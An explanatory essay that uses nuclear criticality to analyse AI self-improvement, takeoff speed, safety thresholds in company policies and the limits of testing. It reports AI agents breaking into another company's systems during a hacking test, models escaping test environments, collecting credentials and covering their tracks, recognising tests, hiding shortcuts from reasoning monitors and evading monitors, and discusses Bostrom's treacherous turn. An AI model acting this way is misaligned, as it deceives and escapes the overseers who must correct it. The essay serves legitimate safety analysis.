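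Size alone is a poor guide to whether AI has anything like a critical mass. By one unofficial estimate, GPT-4 was about a thousand times as large as GPT-2, released four years earlier, which is equivalent to five successive fourfold increases. The models became much more capable, but no single fourfold increase obviously matches the step from chimpanzees to humans.

### Why r = 1 matters

The closest formal counterpart to k is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing power.

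When AI does the research, doubling the efficiency of its software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Better software does not add researchers in this way when people do the research.

If r is 2, doubling the total research effort makes the software four times as efficient, so there are four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but they finish it in half the time. If r is 1, the workforce only doubles and the next doubling takes just as long. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by a factor of 1.4 and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

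In this simple model, each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that computing power stays fixed.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 years |
| 0.99 | 12.8 months |
| 1.00 | 12 months |
| 1.01 | 11.3 months |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months |
| 1.4 | 1 month |

With neutrons, k = 0.99 and k = 1.01 soon lead to opposite outcomes. With AI research, r = 0.99 and r = 1.01 still give almost the same result after ten doublings of research effort, a thousandfold increase. The mathematically sharp boundary at r = 1 would therefore be blurred in practice. Which side of 1 r falls on matters less than how far it is from 1 and how many doublings are possible before software approaches its limits.

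### Current estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates and adds a new one. The ranges below are not all calculated the same way.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models, with growth in lab staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
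| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The new estimate of 1.07 has a very wide range. For comparison, a tank with k = 0.45 would be far from critical, while Yudkowsky puts k at roughly 2.3 in a nuclear explosion.

The last two rows come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, and they acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. For example, their count for language models leaves out computer vision papers, even though language models use ideas from that field. They also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, their figures implied an r of about 0.96.

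In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after AI took over the research, if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way. They say the true value of r could be lower because the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on bigger computers. It could also be higher, since most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run.

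Tadepalli's estimate uses the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a lab can have. This efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and lab staff about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07. Tadepalli also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't hold up the rest. The figure for this second condition is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both figures must be above 1.

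Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the rate of efficiency growth would help settle the question more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

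These estimates describe what would happen after AI had taken over much or all of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong the feedback is now. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. They calculated that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Speed-ups reported by engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though such reports are much less precise than a neutron counter. The feedback therefore seems too weak at present, but Cunningham and colleagues see signs that it is strengthening.

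### Whether a pile is the right model

Critics have pointed out that a pile has two separate variables. The fuel and its arrangement determine k, while the number of neutrons can grow out of control. A crew can add fuel while there are still few neutrons, and more neutrons do not bring the pile closer to critical. The simplest models of self-improvement have only one variable, the AI's ability. In those models r is fixed by how hard research is, so it does not rise as the AI becomes more capable. If r is 0.8, no amount of progress will take it past 1, and if r is 1.2, the process is already above the boundary when AI takes over the research. Either way, there is no critical mass to approach. Some of these critics prefer to compare AI with a fire, which keeps burning if it is hot enough and otherwise goes out.

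This is a good objection to the simplest models. But models in which AI gradually takes over research do have a second variable, the share of the work that AI does, which corresponds to the amount of fuel. While that share is small, a better AI does little to speed up the next improvement.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number that is closer to k in this respect:

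R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later rounds of development. Suppose a is 0.30 and σ is 0.25. If two-thirds of the benefit survives, R is 0.8. If better lab procedures raise that fraction to nine-tenths, R rises to 1.08, although the AI has not changed. Similarly, the solution at Tokaimura that was safe in a narrow column was deadly in a wide tank.

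In Burtsev's model, labs also affect each other much as neighbouring vessels do when they exchange neutrons, because they learn from each other's results and use each other's tools. If two labs each have an R of 0.7 on their own and each passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other, the combined figure is 1.1, which is above the threshold. Someone studying either lab alone would conclude that it was below the threshold.

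In the model, a period above R = 1 can end by itself because research gets harder as a given approach nears its limits. Heat and gas bubbles stop an excursion in a similar way. But nobody has measured χ, a and σ well enough to calculate R for a real lab.

### Computing power and time

AI research needs researchers to think of ideas and computers to test them. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold but the number of experiments stays the same, most of the new researchers may have little to do.

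A shortage of computing power matters less if extra researchers can make up for it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that researchers could replace computing power fairly easily in their baseline model, but not in a second model that assumes progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs.

Ho and Whitfill found that correcting for fixed computing power could cut r to about a third of its value. Their estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates would also be below 1.

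Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examined a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. With equal weights on research labour L and computing power C, and both set to 1 today, the speed of progress is

(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −0.2, the term for L shrinks toward zero as L grows. With C fixed at 1, the speed cannot exceed (½)^(−5), or 32 times today's. Davidson gives the limit as about 30. A cap like this would prevent a runaway in the mathematical sense, but a thirtyfold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into 12 days.

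One reply is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so against the version that counts only experiments near the size of the largest models. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from small experiments, and might get better at it.

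Time could be another limit. Major training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop its generation time, a term physicists also use for chain reactions. He shows that ability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he thinks very unlikely. In Burtsev's model, if R is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the feedback can multiply a small gain by at most 2.25 in a year, however much the lab spends.

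These limits make the most extreme outcomes less likely, but they are less reassuring about progress that is merely too fast for people to manage. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, and feedback sped it up no further, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Continuous or abrupt takeoff

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, made the best-known case for a continuous takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is adequate at it, and people will put it to work. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

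Christiano also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, so large and easy gains were available once selection began to favour it. AI companies are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they are less likely to leave such gains unused.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies may not know which ability is missing. An AI might have most of what it needs but lack, say, good long-term memory, and adding that memory might suddenly make its other abilities far more useful. Christiano's argument is a reason to think a large jump is less likely, because many people are looking for such gaps, but it doesn't rule one out.

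Signs of accelerating AI progress may also appear late in the economy. Ho and Whitfill note that a company might use its best systems mainly for AI research, so progress could accelerate before most of the world knew about it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what happens at the threshold. In Burtsev's model, the effect of the feedback starts from zero as R passes 1, so at first it would be hard to tell from ordinary progress. Similarly, a column at the Idaho plant stayed barely above critical for about 25 minutes without anyone noticing. In either case, it would be correct to say both that the system had crossed a threshold and that nothing abrupt had happened.

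In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it, and expect people, companies and regulators to slow the spread of AI in a similar way. They also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that could pass a critical value, and argue that a capable system gains power over the world only if people give it control. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* also predicts steady improvement across many tasks and no upheaval in any one field, partly because software will remain subject to much the same constraints.

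Slow adoption is less of a constraint inside AI companies, because the developers are also the users. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. This suggests that adoption is not always slow, but it does not show that research has accelerated by a similar amount.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger about what happens outside the labs. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

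### Two different thresholds

Writers often use "takeoff" for two events that could happen separately. One is AI research beginning to accelerate itself. The other is AI becoming able to stop people from correcting it, for instance by evading monitoring or blocking shutdown or retraining.

| Feature of a criticality accident | Self-accelerating research | Defeating human correction |
|---|---|---|
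| A multiplication factor with a boundary at 1 | Yes, in the models | No |
| A threshold that depends on the surroundings | Yes, including computing power and other labs | Yes, including security and the access people grant |
| A delay that may leave time to react | Yes, from training and testing | Not necessarily |
| A process that tends to stop itself | Probably, as research gets harder | No known reason to expect it |
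| Measurements below the threshold that help to locate it | Rough estimates | No accepted method |

The nuclear comparison fits self-accelerating research fairly well, since in both, each step causes the next. Defeating human correction is more like a contest between an AI and its safeguards, in which the AI might need to succeed only once, without any chain of improvements.

The threshold for AI resembles a critical mass in that it depends on the surroundings. An AI that cannot get past one company's safeguards might get past another's. But uranium behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, while an AI with the goal of avoiding correction might cooperate until it was strong enough to resist. Its good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of how it would act later.

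AI could overcome human attempts to correct it even if AI research never became self-accelerating. Yudkowsky and Soares say their case does not depend on a fast takeoff, only on AI continuing to improve until it surpasses people. Research could also become self-accelerating while people kept control.

Acceleration would probably make control harder, though. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to find problems, and that a misaligned AI could tamper with its successors. People would also have less time to repair safeguards between AI generations.

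### No accepted theory of the threshold

Physicists could calculate a critical mass and then correct the figure with neutron counts. No accepted theory predicts where either AI threshold lies or shows that either exists. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* that people are very far from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions.

One difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on what to measure. The value of k does not depend on the choice of units, but descriptions of AI progress often do. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improve roughly linearly on the usual rating scale. Because that scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Most models of r also measure how many AI researchers a computer can run but largely leave out how good those researchers are. Ho and Whitfill remark that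 unlimited copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world.

Extrapolation is also less reliable for AI than for fissile material. The 1/M plot works because a known law connects neutron counts with the critical point. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about how ability and progress are related, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but r could fall later, and an r below 1 could rise.

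*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* includes an imaginary sceptic who asks why anyone should worry when scientists cannot agree where the danger lies. The reply is that the disagreement is a reason to worry more, because it shows that the scientists do not yet understand what they are handling. This is a fair answer when experts agree that a threshold exists and dispute only where it is. With AI, they also dispute whether one exists, and some estimates of r are below 1. Even so, the lack of a theory is not evidence that the next step is safe.

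Better measurements could reduce the uncertainty about self-accelerating research. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending between people, data and computers. Such studies could partly do for r what the Oak Ridge and Los Alamos experiments did for critical mass. An equivalent test of an AI's ability to defeat correction is much harder to design, because the AI might hide that ability.

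## What AI tests and use so far can show

Companies have released increasingly capable AI models, a great many people have used them, and no catastrophe has followed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that daily life changed little when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a computer has to be mistaken for a person in conversation. Optimists infer from this record that the next models will probably be safe too.

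### What wide use supports

The record is good evidence about present systems in their present uses. Suppose people have used a model a billion times without a catastrophe. If the uses were independent, the rule of three would put the risk at no more than three in a billion per use. That would still allow up to three catastrophes, on average, in the next billion uses. More use without a catastrophe would lower the bound on the risk per use, but each use is also another chance for harm.

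Uses of an AI model are not really independent, because every copy of the model has the same weaknesses and people mostly ask for similar things. A billion requests for help with emails would be little evidence of what the model might do if it controlled a power grid.

The reason for the good record has also changed. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company was confident in its earlier models because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. "Severe" here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as capable enough to make large-scale hacking significantly easier, so from then on it had to rely on safeguards. Years of harmless use of weaker models could not show whether those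 safeguards would work, just as mixing small batches in buckets at Tokaimura could not show what would happen in a wide tank.

OpenAI draws much the same distinction in a footnote. It calls past deployment an important source of information about existing risks, but accepts that new kinds of risk may require strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

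In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined how a good safety record could mislead people about AI. In his scenario, early driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents through poor judgement, and each smarter generation causes fewer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Developers then test a much more advanced system in isolation, find it friendly and cooperative, and release it. It keeps behaving well until nobody can stop it, and then pursues goals its developers never intended, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

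An AI with such goals would have a reason to cooperate while it was weak, since people would retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaved. Bostrom also described a version that doesn't require deception. An AI whose goal is to make its developers happy might do useful work for them until it could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

The argument is easiest to assess as a likelihood ratio:

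odds of safe after testing = odds before × P(good behaviour if safe) / P(good behaviour if unsafe)

Suppose a developer starts out thinking a model has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and a safe model is certain to pass the tests. If an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, a safe model is 10 times as likely to pass, and a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 91 per cent. If an unsafe model would behave just as well as a safe one in the tests, the chance stays at 50 per cent no matter how many tests the model passes.

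Faults might be harder to detect in some unsafe models than in others. If a model starts with a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and half of unsafe models would eventually show a fault in testing while the rest never would, a long clean record would raise that chance to 67 per cent. More tests of the same kind could not raise it further, much as more runs at one level do not show how far above it a threshold lies.

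None of this shows that any particular AI is unsafe. Someone who already had good reasons to think a model safe can keep that opinion, but the model's good behaviour adds no support for it if an unsafe model would have behaved the same way.

### Signs of clumsy misbehaviour

One reply is that an AI would probably make clumsy attempts to deceive people before it could do it well. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this the "sordid stumble" in a 2015 response to Bostrom. If he is right, developers should catch unsafe systems while they are still weak.

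Recent models have failed in this way. In mid-2026, AI agents at OpenAI that were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model was responsible. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that earlier versions of that model escaped from isolated test environments, collected login credentials and deliberately covered up what they had done.

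After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether other models would do something similar. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that staff added tempting targets in the security systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model that summer, went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the next model, gives 48 per cent for Sol on a test it describes in similar terms. Both documents report that Astra did not go after the targets in any of the tests.

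These cases count against the simplest version of Bostrom's story, in which an AI seems flawless until it is dangerous. They are weaker evidence about what happens after developers respond. Training may have made Astra respect its limits, or it may have taught Astra to behave well when a situation looks like a test. Either would produce a score of zero. The score shows that something changed between the two models, but a developer would need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

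The speed of AI progress also affects how reassuring early, clumsy attempts at deception should be. If several generations of models try to deceive people but do it badly, developers will probably catch at least one, but they may not if AI goes from clumsy to competent deception in a single generation.

### Thresholds in company policies

Tests of what a model can do give developers better information than the record of use. They are the closest thing AI has to a neutron counter. In principle, they avoid part of Bostrom's problem because they test whether a model is able to cause harm, whatever its goals.

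Many companies have written down which test results would matter. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes the usual approach, which is to set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level at which a specific ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

A company could instead set a limit on the risk itself, as aviation rules do for catastrophic failures. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that such limits are better in principle but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to depend on. They recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

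The table shows how two companies define thresholds for the automation of AI research. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Policy | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment systematically, and publish reports on the risks |
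| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

Unlike a critical mass, these thresholds are human choices. Nobody has found the point at which automated research becomes dangerous, so a doubling and a fivefold speed-up are both judgements. If a model crosses one of these thresholds and nothing bad happens, the company still will not know whether a slightly greater speed-up would be dangerous.

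Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds a safety margin into the company's tests by setting "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is so fast that the margin is no longer adequate, the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. It may also adjust the threshold if a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the model is in fact far away, but nobody can check the distance as a crew can by adding a few fuel rods and counting neutrons again.

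Anthropic once set its margin at a sixfold increase in the scale of its models. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, because its methods could not produce confident forecasts. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical forecasts later.

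A warning also has to lead to action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to follow its strictest recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. It does promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

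*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Some of the policies have since changed. When a threshold is unknown, the most worrying gap is that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. The uranium crust at Novosibirsk was that kind of risk.

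### A threshold OpenAI could not rule out

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI acted on a warning from its tests. The company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rated its newest models High in cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

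By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the definition. It had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The score might partly reflect answers that Astra had seen in training, so staff made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page.

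A score of 100 per cent, like a counter at the top of its scale, cannot show how far beyond that point the model's abilities go. OpenAI had to build a harder test and call in experts to learn more.

OpenAI had said in its framework that it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it paused the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and let other work continue under stricter controls. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, with restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

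OpenAI discovered the ability in a model it had already built, so the warning came in time to affect the model's release but not its creation. The crew at Chicago Pile-1, by contrast, forecast the critical layer several layers before they reached it. The timing matters because, under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can be dangerous during development, before any customer uses it.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with a threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so as not to rely on those assessments alone.

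### How predictable the abilities have been

Broad measures of AI ability have been fairly predictable. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, though the pace might have sped up in 2024.

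Developers can also use smaller models to forecast some of a larger model's results. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted how accurately the model would predict text by using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems, using models trained with no more than a thousandth. It cautioned that other abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing worse on one reasoning test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

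Forecasts are harder when the smaller models cannot do a task at all. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues addressed this by giving small models extra training on the task and observing how the point at which they began to succeed shifted. In some cases the method could predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This warning is useful, but it is less than the sixfold margin Anthropic once aimed for.

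Scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed much more suddenly. This test places a model in unfamiliar environments, a little like video games, without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In September, the foundation's Greg Kamradt said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra had beaten a human benchmark for efficient play on 96 per cent of the levels, a performance he called a "meaningful step change". In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the test's standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

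Nobody could have forecast this from the March scores alone, because a score near zero gives almost no information about how close a model is to succeeding. Gradual improvement in the underlying ability could still have produced this result, for example if a task takes ten steps and a model has to get every one right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
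| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 96% | 66% |

A tester who recorded only completed tasks would see a sudden jump, even though recording individual steps would show steady improvement. It is hard to know in advance which quantity to plot, especially for an ability nobody has seen yet.

Unlike a 1/M plot, METR's curve has no point that marks the threshold. Even with a perfect forecast of ability, nobody would know what time horizon, if any, makes a model dangerous. The difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores in November also shows that the same model can be far more capable with different software around it, so a company that tests a model in one setup may underestimate what users can do with another.

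### A reading of the feedback loop

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a direct measurement of how far AI has taken over AI research. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The 26 per cent figure measures the share of the work that Claude leads, which corresponds to the fuel in a pile in models of gradual automation. It does not measure how much faster the research goes. As a rough guide, if Claude's share took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real speed-up could be greater, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check its work.

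Faster work does not necessarily speed up AI progress by the same amount. Anthropic makes this point in defining its own threshold, which requires the rate of progress to double, not just researchers' productivity. The 26 per cent also does not measure r, the returns to research, on which a runaway would depend.

Claude's share has risen strikingly since February, but two readings are not enough for a forecast. The share would reach 100 per cent in early 2028 if it kept growing by the same number of percentage points each month, or by mid-November 2026 if it kept multiplying at the same rate. Unlike with neutron counts, nobody knows which curve the share should follow, and the last few tasks may be much harder to hand over than the first.

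Anthropic also based the estimate on ratings from its own models, which may be biased about what counts as leading a project, and outsiders would find this hard to check. But if Anthropic used the same method each month, a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is too large to dismiss as noise.

Google DeepMind also treats the pace of its own AI research as evidence. It notes that outsiders may try harder than its testers to get hacking or weapons advice out of a model, so those tests have to be cautious. But it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research with the model, so the company's own experience should be a good guide to how much the model can help.

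### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a neutron counter does not affect the uranium. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The model told safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

Later models show the same tendency. *Overview* says Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from one set of safety checks. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. The figures come from different tests, so they do not show a trend. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of test awareness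 and found the model better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests.

Tests can still reveal misbehaviour if a model recognises them only occasionally. Suppose a model recognised 41 per cent of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, but misbehaved in 56 per cent of the rest, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when tempted. It would misbehave in about a third of all tests and have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing 20 in a row. If it recognised 99 per cent of the tests, its chance of passing all 20 would be 89 per cent. This assumes the model recognises tests at random. In practice, the most revealing tests may be the easiest to recognise, because they tend to involve unusual temptations. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

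Developers often look for hidden intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In October 2026, Google described a training accident that showed how this evidence can become unreliable. A penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly been applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the problem had shrunk.

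This affects safeguards as well as tests, because OpenAI also uses written reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour in daily operation. Forkast reports that two researchers publicly expressed concern that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It also reports that monitors that look only at actions worked better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newer system adds detectors that inspect activity inside the model. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, as it is with neutron counters, but an AI that could deceive people might learn to fool more than one kind of monitor.

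### Learning from a first accident

Nuclear plants had far fewer accidents after the 1960s, partly because people learned from the early ones. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers cannot count on learning from accidents in the same way, because the first serious failure of an AI powerful enough to escape human control could kill everyone. The first attempt to align such a system would therefore have to succeed.

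In a 2022 reply, Paul Christiano agreed that people might get only one attempt at that level, but argued that they could still learn from earlier failures. Weaker systems can fail in related ways, and researchers can study those failures and test remedies. The two therefore disagree mainly about how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident supports Christiano up to a point. The company paused some training for two weeks, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from other internal systems, and extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every test in which models used tools. If the monitoring system now detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected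 to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, which would have been hard to justify without an incident.

OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to this kind of test. This is a useful lesson, similar to many from nuclear plants, but it concerns security around a model. It may apply less well to a system that actively searches for ways around its developers' fixes.

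Stelling and colleagues list reasons why learning from accidents may not be a reliable way to make AI safe. Some harms could be global or irreversible. AI's abilities may improve before safeguards are ready, and competition may push companies to favour speed. An AI might also conceal dangerous abilities or get round restrictions, which could make the evidence from an accident misleading.

The first of these reasons matters most. The nuclear industry could learn from its criticality accidents because each did limited harm. Nobody knows of a similar limit on harm from AI. One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track closely is whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. For such risks, lessons learned afterward would come too late for many of the victims.

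But AI accidents need not all be like that. A break-in by a model, or an attack by a criminal using one, could do serious damage and still leave people able to respond. Such an accident would be especially informative if it exposed a weakness that stronger models would also have. It would be dangerous, though, for developers to fix that one fault and take the quiet period that followed as proof that they had solved the general problem.

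AI companies also have less time than the nuclear industry, which had years to replace equipment and write standards. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after publishing its safety report on GPT-5.6. Lessons would have to reach other companies quickly, and those companies would have to slow down while they applied them.

OpenAI has since proposed that leading developers agree on a series of shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the website ai-today.org, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.
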